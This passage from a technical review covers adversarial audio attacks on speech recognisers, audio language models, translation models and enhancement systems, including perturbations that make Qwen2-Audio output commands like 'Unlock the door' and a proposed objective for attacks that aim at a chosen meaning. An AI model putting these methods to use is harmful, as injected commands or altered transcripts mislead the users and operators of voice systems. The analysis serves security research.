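| Data2Vec large | LibriSpeech | 66.0% | 86.4% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | LibriSpeech | 55.7% | 62.9% | 100% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | LibriSpeech | 50.7% | 49.4% | 100% |
| UniSpeech-SAT base | LibriSpeech | 50.4% | 62.4% | 100% |
| WavLM base | Audiobooks and two other collections | 21.7% | 22.9% | 100% |
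| wav2vec 2.0 large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 36.1% | 100% |
| M-CTC large | None | 7.5% | 3.5% | 76.4% |
| Speech2Text | None | 7.3% | 2.3% | 63.3% |
| CRDNN | None | 5.9% | 1.5% | 86.4% |
| Transformer | None | 6.5% | 1.2% | 90.6% |

The paper caps the WER in the last column at 100%.

Going from 30 to 22 dB, which multiplies the perturbation's amplitude by 2.5, raised the target score for seven of the eight self-supervised models but lowered it for the four models without self-supervised pretraining. A larger perturbation therefore did not make up for the lack of similarity between the surrogate and those four models.

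The type of pretraining speech also matters. The attack worked best on models pretrained on audiobooks, as the surrogates were. It worked much worse on the wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers, even though that model has the same architecture as one of the surrogates.

The 80.9% for HuBERT extra-large is calculated over words, so it does not mean that four out of five recordings produced the exact sentence. For one target, "Now go I can't keep my eyes open", an output with "can" instead of "can't" would score 87.5% but state the opposite. Olivier and colleagues do not report how often the output matched the whole target sentence or had the same meaning.

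Combining the recogniser with a language model, where one was available, helped the attacker, raising the target score by 8 to 17 percentage points. For HuBERT extra-large, the score without a language model was 63.9%. The targets were ordinary English sentences, so a decoder weighted towards plausible text could correct small mistakes in a nearly successful attack, just as it corrects mistakes in ordinary transcription.

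### Is self-supervision the cause?

The models in that table differ in more than their pretraining, so Olivier and colleagues also trained two wav2vec 2.0 networks, base and large, without pretraining. They scored perturbations by comparing characters instead of words, a measure on which two unrelated sentences score about 15 to 20%. Perturbations made on pretrained surrogates with 960 hours of fine-tuning scored 25 to 47% on wav2vec 2.0 models with a different pretrained encoder, but only 7 to 11% on the two networks without pretraining. Perturbations made on either of those two networks scored about 20% on the other and 2 to 4% on the pretrained models.

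Low accuracy alone does not explain why the two networks without pretraining were more resistant. They may have been poorly trained, since their WERs on clean speech were 9.1% and 11.3%. But pretrained models fine-tuned on only 10 hours or 1 hour of speech were no more accurate, with WERs of 11.1% and 24.5%, and they still scored 37 to 43% under perturbations from the two large pretrained models.

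Olivier and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pretraining of both surrogate and target is necessary but not sufficient for transfer. Their result supports this for whole sentences on wav2vec 2.0 networks, but it does not rule out transfer without pretraining if the attack were better or the networks were better trained.

The choice of surrogate also made a large difference. Pretraining on 60,000 hours instead of 960 made wav2vec 2.0 large a better surrogate for four of five other models, by 13 to 22 points. HuBERT large was the best surrogate overall. Models with little fine-tuning were easy to mislead but poor surrogates for other encoders. Dropout also mattered. In one plotted example, leaving it out made the attack on the surrogate faster, but the perturbation no longer worked well on the other models.

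Olivier and colleagues hypothesize that self-supervision matters because of the features that networks learn. Speech is redundant, and people can follow it even after a filter has removed most frequencies. Two similar networks trained only to transcribe can therefore rely on different features. Self-supervised training makes a network predict hidden parts of the input, which arguably forces it to learn as many features as possible. Two networks trained this way would then have more features in common, and a perturbation that exploits those features would work on both. Olivier and colleagues did not measure this overlap.

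They did test a related idea, that more specific goals transfer less well. On an image classifier with ten categories, they tried to control the order of the k most likely categories. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on the surrogate for every k. On a second network, its success rate was above 30% for k = 1 and fell towards the 10% expected by chance as k grew.

The speech experiment used five small Conformers that differed only in their random starting point. At an SNR of at least 30 dB, the attack added the word "But" to the start of the transcript for 96 to 100% of recordings on the surrogate and an average of 18% on the other networks. None of the five had self-supervised pretraining, so a one-word edit can transfer without it. This is encouraging for attackers who need only a small change of meaning. However, "But" is a common first word and barely changes what a sentence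 states, so inserting "not" would be a better test.

### Wrong transcripts transfer without shared pretraining

The four models without self-supervised pretraining hardly ever produced the target, but their WER against the spoken words still reached 63 to 91% (last column of the table above). The perturbations probably destroyed much of the original meaning in these models, even though they failed to replace it with the chosen one.

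Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR*, found the same for untargeted attacks between models that use no self-supervision. They computed perturbations on two sizes of Whisper and three sizes of Speech2Text, and tested each one on all five models with 500 LibriSpeech recordings. At an SNR of 30 dB, a PGD perturbation from Whisper base raised the WER of Whisper tiny from 6.0% to 53.5%, but raised the WER of the three Speech2Text models only to 16–21%. A perturbation from the largest Speech2Text model raised WER to 47% and 50% on the two smaller Speech2Text models, and to 14% and 18% on the two Whisper models. White noise at the same SNR had almost no effect.

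Whisper tiny and Whisper base differ in size and don't share weights, so the stronger transfer within a family must come from similar training and design. Transfer also depends on the attack method. When Gao and colleagues restricted the gradient to the part of the recording that contains speech, the perturbation from the largest Speech2Text model raised Whisper tiny's WER to 36% instead of 18%.

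Models may also share weaknesses because they learn similar short patterns from speech. In *Time Shuffle*, Deng, Ye and colleagues cut each phoneme (a speech sound that distinguishes words) into three pieces and put the pieces in random order. They say people could no longer understand the result, but a wav2vec model's WER rose only from 2% to 20%, and a Conformer's from 2% to 24%. These recognisers evidently rely on patterns shorter than a phoneme, and can use them even in the wrong order. A CRDNN's WER rose to 47%, so it depended more on the order.

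Deng and colleagues then used shuffled copies of the recording during the search to steer the perturbation towards these short patterns, and report that this improved transferability between speech recognisers by about 23%. Their explanation is compatible with the one based on self-supervision. Short patterns that most recognisers learn could be enough to transfer a wrong transcript, while transferring a whole chosen sentence needs the larger overlap that similar pretraining provides.

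### Pushing several encoders away from the original

If related models share an encoder, an attacker can aim at the representation and ignore the text. T-SemAttack, by Zhang and colleagues, does this with several surrogates at once. For surrogate encoders f₁ to f_K, it minimises

λ₁ Σₖ cos(fₖ(x), fₖ(x + δ)) + λ₂ M(x, δ) + λ₃ ‖δ‖₂, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The first term sums the cosine similarities between the original and altered representations, averaged over the frames. It falls as the vectors turn away from their original directions. M penalises the part of the perturbation that a model of hearing predicts the speech will not mask. The last term keeps the perturbation small, and the weights λ balance the three terms, none of which uses a transcript.

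The surrogates are HuBERT, the Whisper encoder, a speech tokenizer and a hand-designed summary of the sound spectrum. A speech tokenizer encodes speech as vectors, then replaces them with entries from a fixed list so that a language model can process the speech as a sequence of tokens.

The attack affected the surrogates to very different degrees. In HuBERT, the similarity between the original and altered vectors fell from 0.88 at the input to 0.08 in the last layer, where they were almost perpendicular. In Whisper's last layer, the similarity was still 0.85, an angle of about 31 degrees. Yet Whisper's transcripts had a WER above 100%, so the size of the angle is a poor guide to the damage. The number of changed tokens is not a reliable guide either. T-SemAttack changed nearly all tokens in the speech tokenizer, but random noise changed 56% of them, and recognisers generally coped well with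 such noise.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a direction that all surrogates share. For each recording, every encoder has a gradient gₖ, which gives the direction in which a small perturbation changes its representation fastest. After scaling all gradients to length 1, they used a standard matrix decomposition to find the direction u that maximises

Σₖ (gₖ · u)²

They then ran the attack on 30 recordings with only this shared component, and again with only the remainder, under the same perturbation budget. On HuBERT, the shared component alone gave a WER of 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack and 26% for the remainder.

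This shows that one direction accounts for most of the attack's effect on HuBERT. It is weak evidence that unrelated models share the direction, because HuBERT's own gradient was used to calculate it. Such a direction u exists for any set of gradients, even unrelated ones, and it could lie close to HuBERT's gradient. Repeating the comparison on a recogniser that was not a surrogate would be more informative.

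The exact shape of the perturbation matters. When Zhang and colleagues shifted the same perturbation in time, so that it no longer lined up with the speech, HuBERT's WER dropped from 193% to 14%. Halving the amplitude, which raises the SNR by 6 dB, still left a WER of 59%. They didn't report how quieter versions affected models outside the set of surrogates.

### Results on unseen recognisers

Zhang and colleagues tested nine recognisers, including three commercial ones. On LibriTTS, a collection of read English, the average word error rate (WER) rose to 61.3% at 16.3 dB, where the perturbation has about 15% of the speech's amplitude. Slightly louder random noise gave a WER of 3.4%. Two of the nine use the HuBERT and Whisper encoders that served as surrogates, so the table separates them from the other seven.

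| Test set | SNR | Random noise, all systems | Whisper | HuBERT | Seven other systems, average | Seven other systems, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriTTS, English | 16.3 dB | 3.4% | 111% | 157% | 41% | 20–64% |
| Seed-TTS, English | 17.6 dB | 5.2% | 126% | 189% | 60% | 30–104% |
| Seed-TTS, Chinese | 17.7 dB | 4.3% | 109% | not tested | 42% | 6–145% |

The average error rate on LibriTTS was thus about 41% when the attacker had no access to the target system. This is still twelve times the error rate under random noise, even though the attack used no gradients from any of the seven systems. However, the results varied widely between systems. On Chinese speech, the error rate was 145% for the open model VibeVoice-ASR but only 6.3% for Doubao, a commercial system. Zhang and colleagues suggest that encoders share input features and semantic structure, which would explain why the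 attack transfers at all but not why it failed on Doubao. The commercial systems' encoders are secret, so their relation to the surrogates is unknown.

Qwen2-Audio provides clearer evidence of inheritance because it reuses Whisper's encoder. The perturbation raised its WER on LibriTTS from 3.0% to 97.3%, compared with an average of 58.3% across all combinations of test set and audio language model. But the perturbation also targeted three other representations, so the result does not show how much of the increase came through the shared encoder.

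### Changed or destroyed meaning?

A recogniser's WER can exceed 100% when it outputs long made-up sentences or repeated text, so the only way to tell what happened to the meaning is to read the transcripts.

The paper gives one sample transcript for each of three recognisers. When the speaker said "roaming endlessly around the park she wants to go home", Whisper's output began with garbled text about the Olympics and a "free world home", then repeated "have fun watching people?" three times. The attack destroyed the meaning, although each repeated phrase is grammatical English. The paper reports a word error rate (WER) of 250%, which is possible only if the question marks count as words; without them, the rate is 220%.

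VibeVoice-ASR turned a sentence about a room's acoustics and a snack into several short statements, ending with "i hope you do not think it is too late", with a WER of 116%. Each statement is grammatical and conveys something the speaker did not say, but together they ramble. A reader might think the speaker was confused, so this is a borderline case of changed meaning.

Qwen3-ASR's transcript of the same sentence starts with "i remember we are going to coast beach in lantau" and then becomes less coherent. Its WER was the lowest of the three, at 88%, but its opening is the most convincing false statement. These examples suggest that T-SemAttack mostly destroys meaning and sometimes replaces part of it by accident, but three selected transcripts aren't enough to tell how often either happens.

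### Pulling the sound towards another recording

An attacker can also pull the representation towards a recording of the wanted sentence. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, added such a term to three existing exact-sentence attacks on DeepSpeech2. If x_t is a recording of the target sentence and E is a layer of a self-supervised encoder, the new objective is

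existing loss + β · (1 − cos(E(x + δ), E(x_t)))

They tested the results on Whisper large and two commercial recognisers. Adding the extra term to Carlini and Wagner's attack raised the success rate on Whisper from 29.5% to 60.0% and left the SNR unchanged at 8.8 dB. Adding it to the FAAG attack, which alters only the start of a recording, raised the rate from 10.5% to 42.0% but also made the perturbation about 25% larger.

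However, success means only that more than half of the characters differ from the original transcript. The attack is designed to make the surrogate output a chosen sentence, but the researchers score it as untargeted on the other models. They leave better transfer of targeted attacks to future work. With the extra term, the perturbations are also very loud, at 22 to 40% of the speech's amplitude.

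The benefit shrank as Jin and colleagues moved to higher layers of the encoder, although they had expected those layers to work best because they represent more of the linguistic content. They suggest that lower layers represent basic acoustic patterns that most recognisers share, while higher layers depend more on how a particular model was trained. If that is right, a published encoder's higher layers help mainly against models built on it. The experiment does not test this, because the score does not measure whether a higher layer made the chosen sentence more likely.

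### Rebuilding the recording from altered features

The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* adds its perturbation to the representation and then turns the result back into sound:

x′ = V(E(x) + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ ‖E(x)‖

E is the self-supervised encoder WavLM, and V is a vocoder, a network that generates a waveform from the encoder's vectors. δ is a change to the vectors, not the recording, and by default its norm can be up to 10% of theirs. The search lowers the probability that Whisper small assigns to the correct transcript, so the attack is untargeted.

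The altered LibriSpeech recordings had a WER of 75.4% on Whisper small, 53.0% on Whisper large, 39.8% on a HuBERT recogniser and 42.1% on a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser. Without the attack term in the objective, the rebuilt recordings had a WER of 6.6% on Whisper small, compared with 4.75% for the originals, so the vocoder alone does not explain these errors. Ten volunteers transcribed the altered recordings with a WER of 5.47%, so the words remained clear to people.

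Its 10% limit on the vectors can't be compared with an SNR. The vocoder generates every sample anew, and a waveform can sound almost the same as the original while differing from it at most points. The limit is therefore a poor measure of how much the sound changes, and the paper instead compares attacks by automatic ratings of sound quality.

The transfer from Whisper to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 fits the idea that self-supervised encoders share features, since the perturbation passes through the vectors of WavLM, another self-supervised encoder. But the experiments used only WavLM, and a different encoder or vocoder might have given equally good results. The transfer might then have another cause, such as the restriction to changes that sound like speech.

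### Choosing the output through the encoder alone

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, do aim for chosen outputs. They generated a spoken version of a command, recorded its encoder vectors H₁ to H_L, and searched for one perturbation that would move any recording close to them:

minimise the average over recordings x of (1/L) Σₜ (1 − cos(hₜ(x + δ), Hₜ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.02

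Here hₜ is the vector for frame t. The search uses gradients from Qwen2-Audio's encoder, not its language model. The perturbation has to work for every recording, so the attacker computes it once and can add it to speech not used in the search. The table shows how often Qwen2-Audio's output exactly matched the command, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing, on 1,000 recordings from each of three collections.

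| Recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone-style speech | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| Audiobooks | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| One-word commands | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
| Average of the three | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

For "Hey Qwen", they also accepted other spellings of the name. Random noise with the same bound never produced any of the commands. These successes meet a much stricter standard than the word scores of Olivier and colleagues, and they show that controlling the encoder can be enough to control the text. Leaving out the language model also halved the memory needed and made the search 3.7 times as fast.

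The size of the perturbation is less certain. Ziv and colleagues give no SNR. If the speech has an average amplitude of 0.1, the bound of 0.02 guarantees only that the SNR is at least 14 dB, and if the average amplitude is 0.05, at least 8 dB. They call the perturbation imperceptible but report no listening test. A test is particularly important here because the search tries to match the representation of a spoken command, so the result might sound like a faint version of that command, in which case the recogniser would have made no mistake.

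They also argue that the attack threatens every system that reuses a public encoder, but they tested only one model and took the gradients from that model's own encoder. To test this claim, they would have had to compute the perturbation on the published Whisper encoder and then try it on Qwen2-Audio and other systems that reuse that encoder.

### How transfer learning affects the cost of each goal

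An attacker with full access to a model gains nothing from related models, because they don't change the smallest perturbation that works on it. Pretraining might still make that perturbation larger. When Olivier and colleagues attacked their surrogates directly with one fixed budget, the attack scored 99% or more on the two networks without pretraining, and between 31% and 94% on pretrained models with 960 hours of fine-tuning. But it scored about 98% on the wav2vec 2.0 base models with at most 100 hours of fine-tuning, so pretraining alone did not protect them. The more accurate recognisers were generally harder to control, and dropout may have weakened the search on some models more than on others.

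An attacker without access to the target model has to rely on a surrogate, and shared pretraining lets an exact-sentence attack succeed with a smaller perturbation. Six models with pretraining similar to the surrogates' transcribed at least half of the target sentence's words at 30 dB, while the four without self-supervised pretraining were still far below half at 22 dB. Reaching half on those four would therefore take a perturbation more than 8 dB louder, or more than 2.5 times the amplitude. The two models pretrained on other speech also stayed below half at 22 dB, so the advantage depends on how similar the pretraining is.

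Similar pretraining also helps an attacker destroy the meaning, but the attacker needs it less. The perturbations that raised the WER of every self-supervised model to 100% still raised it to at least 63% on the other models. T-SemAttack did considerable damage to most recognisers outside its set of surrogates, although at 16 to 18 dB.

Making a model output a chosen meaning in any wording is never harder than making it output an exact sentence with that meaning, so shared pretraining should make attacks on meaning easier too. How much easier is unknown, because none of the transfer experiments scored the outputs for meaning.

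## Can an attack aim at a meaning rather than an exact sentence?

The closest published examples are attacks on speech translation. Liu and colleagues made translation models replace what a speaker had said with a chosen insult. They searched for perturbations that would produce an exact sentence in each language they used, and accepted other wordings with the same meaning only when they scored the results. The insult often appeared even in languages they had not used to compute the perturbation.

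### Does pretraining make translation models hard to attack?

A speech translation model translates a recording in one language into text, and sometimes speech, in another. Liu and colleagues attacked Nvidia's Canary model and several versions of Seamless, Meta's family of multilingual translation models. Both have a speech encoder and a decoder that produces one token at a time, and a special token at the start of the output sets the output language.

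Liu and colleagues write that Seamless is hard to attack because it has many parameters and gained a strong understanding of semantics from large-scale pretraining. They use this claim to motivate their design but don't test it. A test would require a similar model without pretraining. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim in *When Translators Refuse to Translate* and list transfer learning as another cause. The two papers share six authors. Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment, in which they attacked Seamless M4T v2, a model with 2.3 billion parameters, on 500 French and 500 German recordings with a maximum-norm bound of 0.01. The English translations changed, but the embedding similarity between the old and new translations averaged 0.70 for French and 0.71 for German. They conclude that the model's grasp of meaning is robust.

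The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the attack did not try to change the meaning. It only had to change the first token of the translation, so turning "Does your arm hurt you?" into "Is your arm hurting?" counted as a success. A similarity of 0.7 also doesn't guarantee that the meaning survived. "But the revolution is holding back this development" became "Even the revolution frames the development", with a similarity of 0.71. When Liu and colleagues aimed at a chosen meaning on M4T v2, they reached it in 25 of 60 cases with the same nominal bound of 0.01, and in 54 with a bound of 0.1.

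Wu and colleagues instead propose making the model return the speaker's words untranslated. They report an 87.5% success rate with a budget of 0.001 and argue that this takes much less than changing the meaning. But their search starts by adding background music with an amplitude of 0.1 to the speech, and the budget limits only how far the added sound can differ from that music. The whole added signal is therefore about 100 times as large as the budget.

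### One target sentence for each language

To make Seamless output "Are you insane?", Liu and colleagues first translate the sentence into each language they want to attack. They then search for one perturbation that minimises the summed loss over all these languages l and all tokens m of each target sentence t:

L(δ) = −Σₗ Σₘ log P(tₗ,ₘ | earlier tokens, language l, x + δ)

They call this teacher forcing, which normally means giving the decoder the correct earlier tokens while it predicts the next one. Their printed algorithm instead gives the decoder the tokens it has just produced.

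The sum over languages is their main way of dealing with the model's grasp of semantics. Seamless maps speech from every language into a shared space of meanings, and the decoder produces text in the requested language from there. A perturbation computed for English alone might exploit a quirk of the English output. One that also has to work in Mandarin, German and French should move the representation closer to the meaning that the four sentences share, so it should also work in Italian or Spanish.

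They also adapt the target sentence to the model by translating it back and forth between several languages with Seamless's own text translation. The version that comes back most often becomes the new target. "Are you insane?" became "Are you crazy?", and "Shame on you" became "You should be ashamed". The method chooses among wordings only at this step, before the search begins. The step can also shift the meaning, as when "You make me sick" became "You made me sick". Liu and colleagues report that the new targets brought the outputs closer to the intended meaning at every budget, with the clearest gains in languages left out of the search. Two of their five targets stayed the same, so this result is based on the other three.

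Finally, they filter the perturbation to keep only frequencies between 1 and 4 kHz. They say this makes it less noticeable and helps it work more generally.

The search stops early only if the output in every attacked language exactly matches its target text. The attack therefore aims to produce up to four exact sentences at once, which is a narrower goal than producing one exact sentence, and much narrower than conveying one meaning in any wording.

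### Success in each language

Liu and colleagues judged success by embedding similarity and entailment between the output and the target, with thresholds taken from their paraphrases. They used 12 recordings, two in each of six languages, and five target sentences, which gives 60 cases per condition. The table shows how many cases succeeded on Seamless Large with a bound of 0.1. Brackets mark languages the search did not use.

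| Languages used in the search | English | Mandarin | German | French | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52 | (19) | (27) | (30) | (14) | (22) |
| English, Mandarin | 58 | 59 | (37) | (39) | (34) | (35) |
| English, Mandarin, German | 58 | 56 | 58 | (53) | (49) | (51) |
| English, Mandarin, German, French | 58 | 57 | 56 | 57 | (53) | (55) |

When the search used only English, the attack controlled the English text much better than the meaning. The altered recordings produced the insult in English in 52 cases but in Italian in only 14. Raising the bound on the perturbation from 0.1 to 0.5 increased successes in the other five languages only from 112 to 118 out of 300. Adding languages to the search helped far more. With four languages, the attack succeeded in 108 of 120 Italian and Spanish cases.

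Those 108 successes are the best evidence that an attack can transmit a meaning without specifying the words, since the search contained no Italian or Spanish text. The average embedding similarity to the target was 0.70 in Italian and 0.74 in Spanish, but 0.89 to 0.94 in the four languages used in the search. An identical sentence scores 1, so the Italian and Spanish outputs probably differed from the target more often. The result also suggests that large-scale multilingual training can help an attacker, because languages share a space of meanings and the false sentence can therefore appear in languages the attacker never considered.

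Some of the successes are doubtful. In German, the English-only search had 27 successes, but the average entailment score over all 60 cases was 0.12. Even if every failure scored zero, the 27 successes would average only 0.27, while an identical sentence scores about 0.98. Either the entailment threshold was very low for some targets, or an output could count as a success on embedding similarity alone. Embeddings represent negation poorly, so a human reader might reject some of the successes.

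With a bound of 0.01, successes in English rose from 32 to 47 when the search also had to produce Mandarin, German and French. The extra languages don't make the task easier, since any perturbation that produces all four sentences also produces the English one. In at least 15 cases, the English-only search missed a perturbation within the bound that gave the chosen meaning in English. Similarly, Canary's successes in English at a bound of 0.1 rose from 4 to 10 out of 10 when the search used all four languages the model supports. These models can look robust against a weak search, which may be partly why researchers consider them hard to attack.

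### How large is a perturbation bound of 0.1?

Liu and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible and use a default bound of 0.1, but they don't report the signal's scale or an SNR. If the samples were 16-bit integers, 0.1 would be less than one step, so the waveform probably runs from −1 to 1. On that scale, the perturbation can reach a tenth of the largest possible amplitude.

For speech with an average amplitude of 0.1, which is fairly loud, this gives the lowest possible SNR at each bound. The table compares this SNR with PESQ, an automatic rating of speech quality that runs from about 1 to 4.5, and with the number of English successes when the search used only English. "Random noise" is noise of the same magnitude as the perturbation.

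| Bound | Lowest possible SNR | PESQ, perturbation | PESQ, random noise | Successes out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −14 dB | 1.14 | 1.07 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 0 dB | 1.41 | 1.45 | 52 |
| 0.01 | 20 dB | 2.37 | 2.66 | 32 |

The real SNRs are higher, because the perturbation doesn't reach the bound in every sample and the filter removes some of its energy. If the perturbation's average amplitude is a third of the bound, the SNR is about 10 dB at a bound of 0.1 and 30 dB at 0.01. Halving the speech's average amplitude lowers each value by 6 dB.

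The PESQ ratings also suggest that a bound of 0.1 produces clearly audible noise. Liu and colleagues say that their perturbations sound better than random noise of the same magnitude, but the two have about the same PESQ rating at 0.1, and the perturbation is rated worse at 0.01. The perturbation does better mainly on a measure of how well the speaker's voice is preserved, calculated with Seamless's own speaker encoder. At a bound of 0.1, it scored 0.42 on that measure, and random noise scored 0.15.

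In a listening test with 20 people, Liu and colleagues found that most perturbations at 0.1 did not significantly affect how people perceived the content of the speech. This is evidence that the speech remained intelligible, which a meaning-changing attack needs, but listeners may still have heard the perturbation. On their rating scale, a score of 3 out of 5 means only that the sound meets minimum standards and the content is understandable.

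Under a fixed bound, attacks also succeed more often on some recordings than on others. At a bound of 0.01, Liu and colleagues' results for all six output languages add up to 43 successes out of 60 for the Mandarin recordings and 25 out of 60 for the Spanish ones. The differences are small at larger bounds, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the language of the recording hardly matters. With two recordings per language, the difference at 0.01 might come from the loudness of individual recordings.

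The result at 0.01 is therefore the most useful for judging how large a perturbation the attack needs. At that level, the attack reached the chosen meaning in English in about half the cases, or in 47 of 60 with the better search. If the speech was as loud as assumed here, the perturbation's amplitude was at most 10% of the speech's. Without the actual SNRs, we can't compare this result closely with those for Whisper.

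### Music that translates into a sentence

Liu and colleagues also noticed that translation models turn instrumental music into sentences, and they used this to create music that a model translates as a chosen insult. They generated the music with a diffusion model, which produces sound by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. To steer the translation toward the insult, they adjusted that starting point and the encoders for chords and beat. On Seamless Large, with one output language at a time, the attack succeeded for 6 of 10 targets in Italian, 8 each in German and French, 9 each in English and Spanish, and all 10 in Mandarin. When the music was played through a loudspeaker, a version of the attack trained to survive the resulting distortion succeeded in about half of the tests.

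These results show that a translation model can return a coherent sentence when nobody has said anything. They don't measure how large a change to speech has to be to replace its meaning, because the music contains no speech. There is also no perturbation budget, since the attacker controls the whole sound.

### Replacing the words in enhanced speech

Speech enhancement removes background noise from a recording, for example in a hearing aid or a telephone system. Its output is sound, so an attack could make people hear words that the speaker never said. In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) tested this with white-box access on 100 pairs of recordings. In each pair, they altered a noisy recording so that its enhanced version would resemble a clean recording of a different sentence.

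If Y is the spectrogram of the noisy recording, S that of the target recording and f the enhancement network, the attack minimises

Σ |f(Y + δ) − S|², subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

where the sum runs over all times and frequencies. The network has to reproduce another recording, including its voice and timing, so this goal is even narrower than an exact sentence. To measure success, Makarov and colleagues transcribed the output with five versions of Whisper and calculated the average WER against the words of the target recording. Here a low WER means a successful attack.

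The table shows results for a network that maps the noisy spectrogram directly to a clean one. In every row after the first, the search also used a model of hearing to shape the perturbation, with the same tolerance each time.

| SNR | Amplitude relative to the noisy recording | WER against the target |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 dB (no limits) | 140% | 2% |
| 5.6 dB | 52% | 17% |
| 12.9 dB | 23% | 20% |
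| 21.2 dB | 8.7% | 45% |
| 32.5 dB | 2.4% | 117% |

Without limits on the perturbation, the network's output matched the target words almost perfectly, but the perturbation was louder than the original recording. At 12.9 dB, the output still contained most of the target words but scored only 2.5 out of 5 on an automatic rating of sound quality. At 21.2 dB, the word error rate (WER) had more than doubled. At 32.5 dB, it was about as high as expected for an unrelated sentence, so the attack had mostly failed. The output at that level might be the speaker's own words with less noise.

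The WER varied widely between pairs. At 12.9 dB, its mean was 20% and its standard deviation was 102 percentage points. A single pair with a WER of 1,000% would add 10 points to the mean and be enough to create a spread of that size, so many pairs may have had very few errors. Makarov and colleagues don't report how often the results preserved the target's meaning, and a mean WER of 45% could include both complete successes and complete failures.

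The SNRs are also relative to the noisy recording, which contains background noise as well as speech. When the background noise is as loud as the speech, the SNR relative to the speech alone is about 3 dB lower. In the collection's noisiest recordings, it is about 4 dB lower.

A second network, which multiplies each value of the noisy spectrogram by a correction factor, was about as easy to attack as the first, with a WER of 23% at 12.9 dB. A diffusion model was much harder to control. It starts from the noisy recording with random noise added and produces clean speech in 25 steps that also use new random noise. With the same budget and hearing tolerance, the WER was 80% for the diffusion model, compared with 20% for the first network, and the perturbation was louder, at 7.9 dB. Without any limits, the WER was still 47%, even though the perturbation had 3.5 times the amplitude of the recording.

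Part of this resistance comes from the random noise. When Makarov and colleagues kept the random noise fixed throughout the attack, the WER without limits fell from 47% to 27%, and the perturbation became quieter. The number of steps also matters. With new random noise each time, the WER was 22% for a model with 15 steps and 57% for one with 35.

They describe the diffusion model as robust by design, but the comparison shows only that it resists this particular search better. Their attack used only 150 search steps, and randomness makes each gradient a less reliable guide. An attack that averages gradients over many random draws, or runs for longer, might need a much smaller perturbation.

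Makarov and colleagues trained the three networks on 86 hours of speech, and none is a large pretrained recogniser, so their experiments don't test whether large-scale pretraining makes attacks harder. Olivier and Raj made versions of Whisper output a fixed sentence at average SNRs of 27 to 41 dB, so the enhancement networks needed louder perturbations despite having far less training. This could be because an attack on a recogniser only has to produce the target text, whereas an attack on an enhancement network has to make it generate all the sounds of another recording.

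### Accepting any sentence with the right meaning

An attack that really aims at a meaning would accept every sentence in a set S. If the attacker wants the valve opened, S contains "open the valve", "go ahead and open the valve" and many others. The attack would maximise the total probability of the set:

P(S | x + δ) = Σ P(y | x + δ), summed over all sentences y in S

Liu and colleagues also add terms together, but their terms are the logarithms of the probabilities, one for each language. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the loss stays high if even one target sentence is improbable. Their attack therefore has to make every target sentence probable, while an attack aimed at a meaning has to do so for only one.

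With the new objective, the attacker would not have to guess which wording is easiest. The gradient of log P(S | x + δ) is an average of the gradients for the individual sentences in S, weighted by their current probabilities. If the model gives "open the valve" a probability of 2% and "go ahead and open the valve" 6%, the longer sentence gets three times the weight. The weights change as the search changes these probabilities.

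But a high total probability doesn't guarantee that the decoder will output one of the paraphrases. If ten paraphrases have a probability of 6% each, their total is 60%, yet a decoder that returns the most probable transcript will choose a sentence outside the set if that sentence has 30%. The search would have to check the actual output and eventually concentrate on one paraphrase. A simpler version would run an exact-sentence attack on each paraphrase and keep the quietest perturbation that works, but this would take more computation.

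A list of paraphrases is always incomplete. A language model could instead judge whether each output has the intended meaning. Its verdict on a finished sentence provides no gradient for the waveform, but there is a standard way to estimate one. The attacker samples transcripts from the recogniser, gives each a reward r(y) of 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise, and uses

∇ E[r(y)] = E[r(y) · ∇ log P(y | x + δ)]

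This raises the probability of the accepted transcripts. But at the start, a recogniser that gives nearly all its probability to the true words will almost never produce an acceptable sample, so almost every reward is zero and the search has no direction. The attacker could begin with an ordinary exact-sentence search and switch to the judge once some samples have the right meaning.

The search would also exploit the judge's mistakes. A judge that compares embeddings might accept "don't open the valve" as a match for "open the valve", and the search would return the negation if it needed a smaller perturbation. A different judge should therefore score the final outputs, and people should check a sample of them. An attack that accepts any new meaning is even harder to specify, because its target set contains every coherent sentence that differs in meaning from what the speaker said.

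One literature search found no published test of such an objective on speech recognition, although one may exist. T-SemAttack, by Zhang and colleagues, doesn't need a target sentence, but it doesn't aim for a particular meaning. Markert and colleagues inserted a negation to cancel a user's command. A command can usually be negated in several ways, but they aimed at one fixed sentence each time.

The untranslation attack by Wu and colleagues is the closest in structure to an attack that aims at a meaning. It stops when a language classifier labels the output as the speaker's language, so it can accept many different outputs. Its loss also targets the full probability distribution that the model produces when transcribing, so "This" can keep some probability where "It" is the most likely word. Replacing one exact target with this distribution and reducing the decoder's attention to the language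 token together raised the success rate from 90.8% to 93.5%. However, the attack accepts outputs based on their language rather than their meaning, and it is designed to preserve the meaning of the speech.

A first test could take the paraphrases that Liu and colleagues used for scoring and make them alternative targets. Running the attack on the same recordings and reporting the SNR would show how many decibels quieter the perturbation could be if the attacker accepted other wordings.

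## What can a listener hear, and how does that change the budget?

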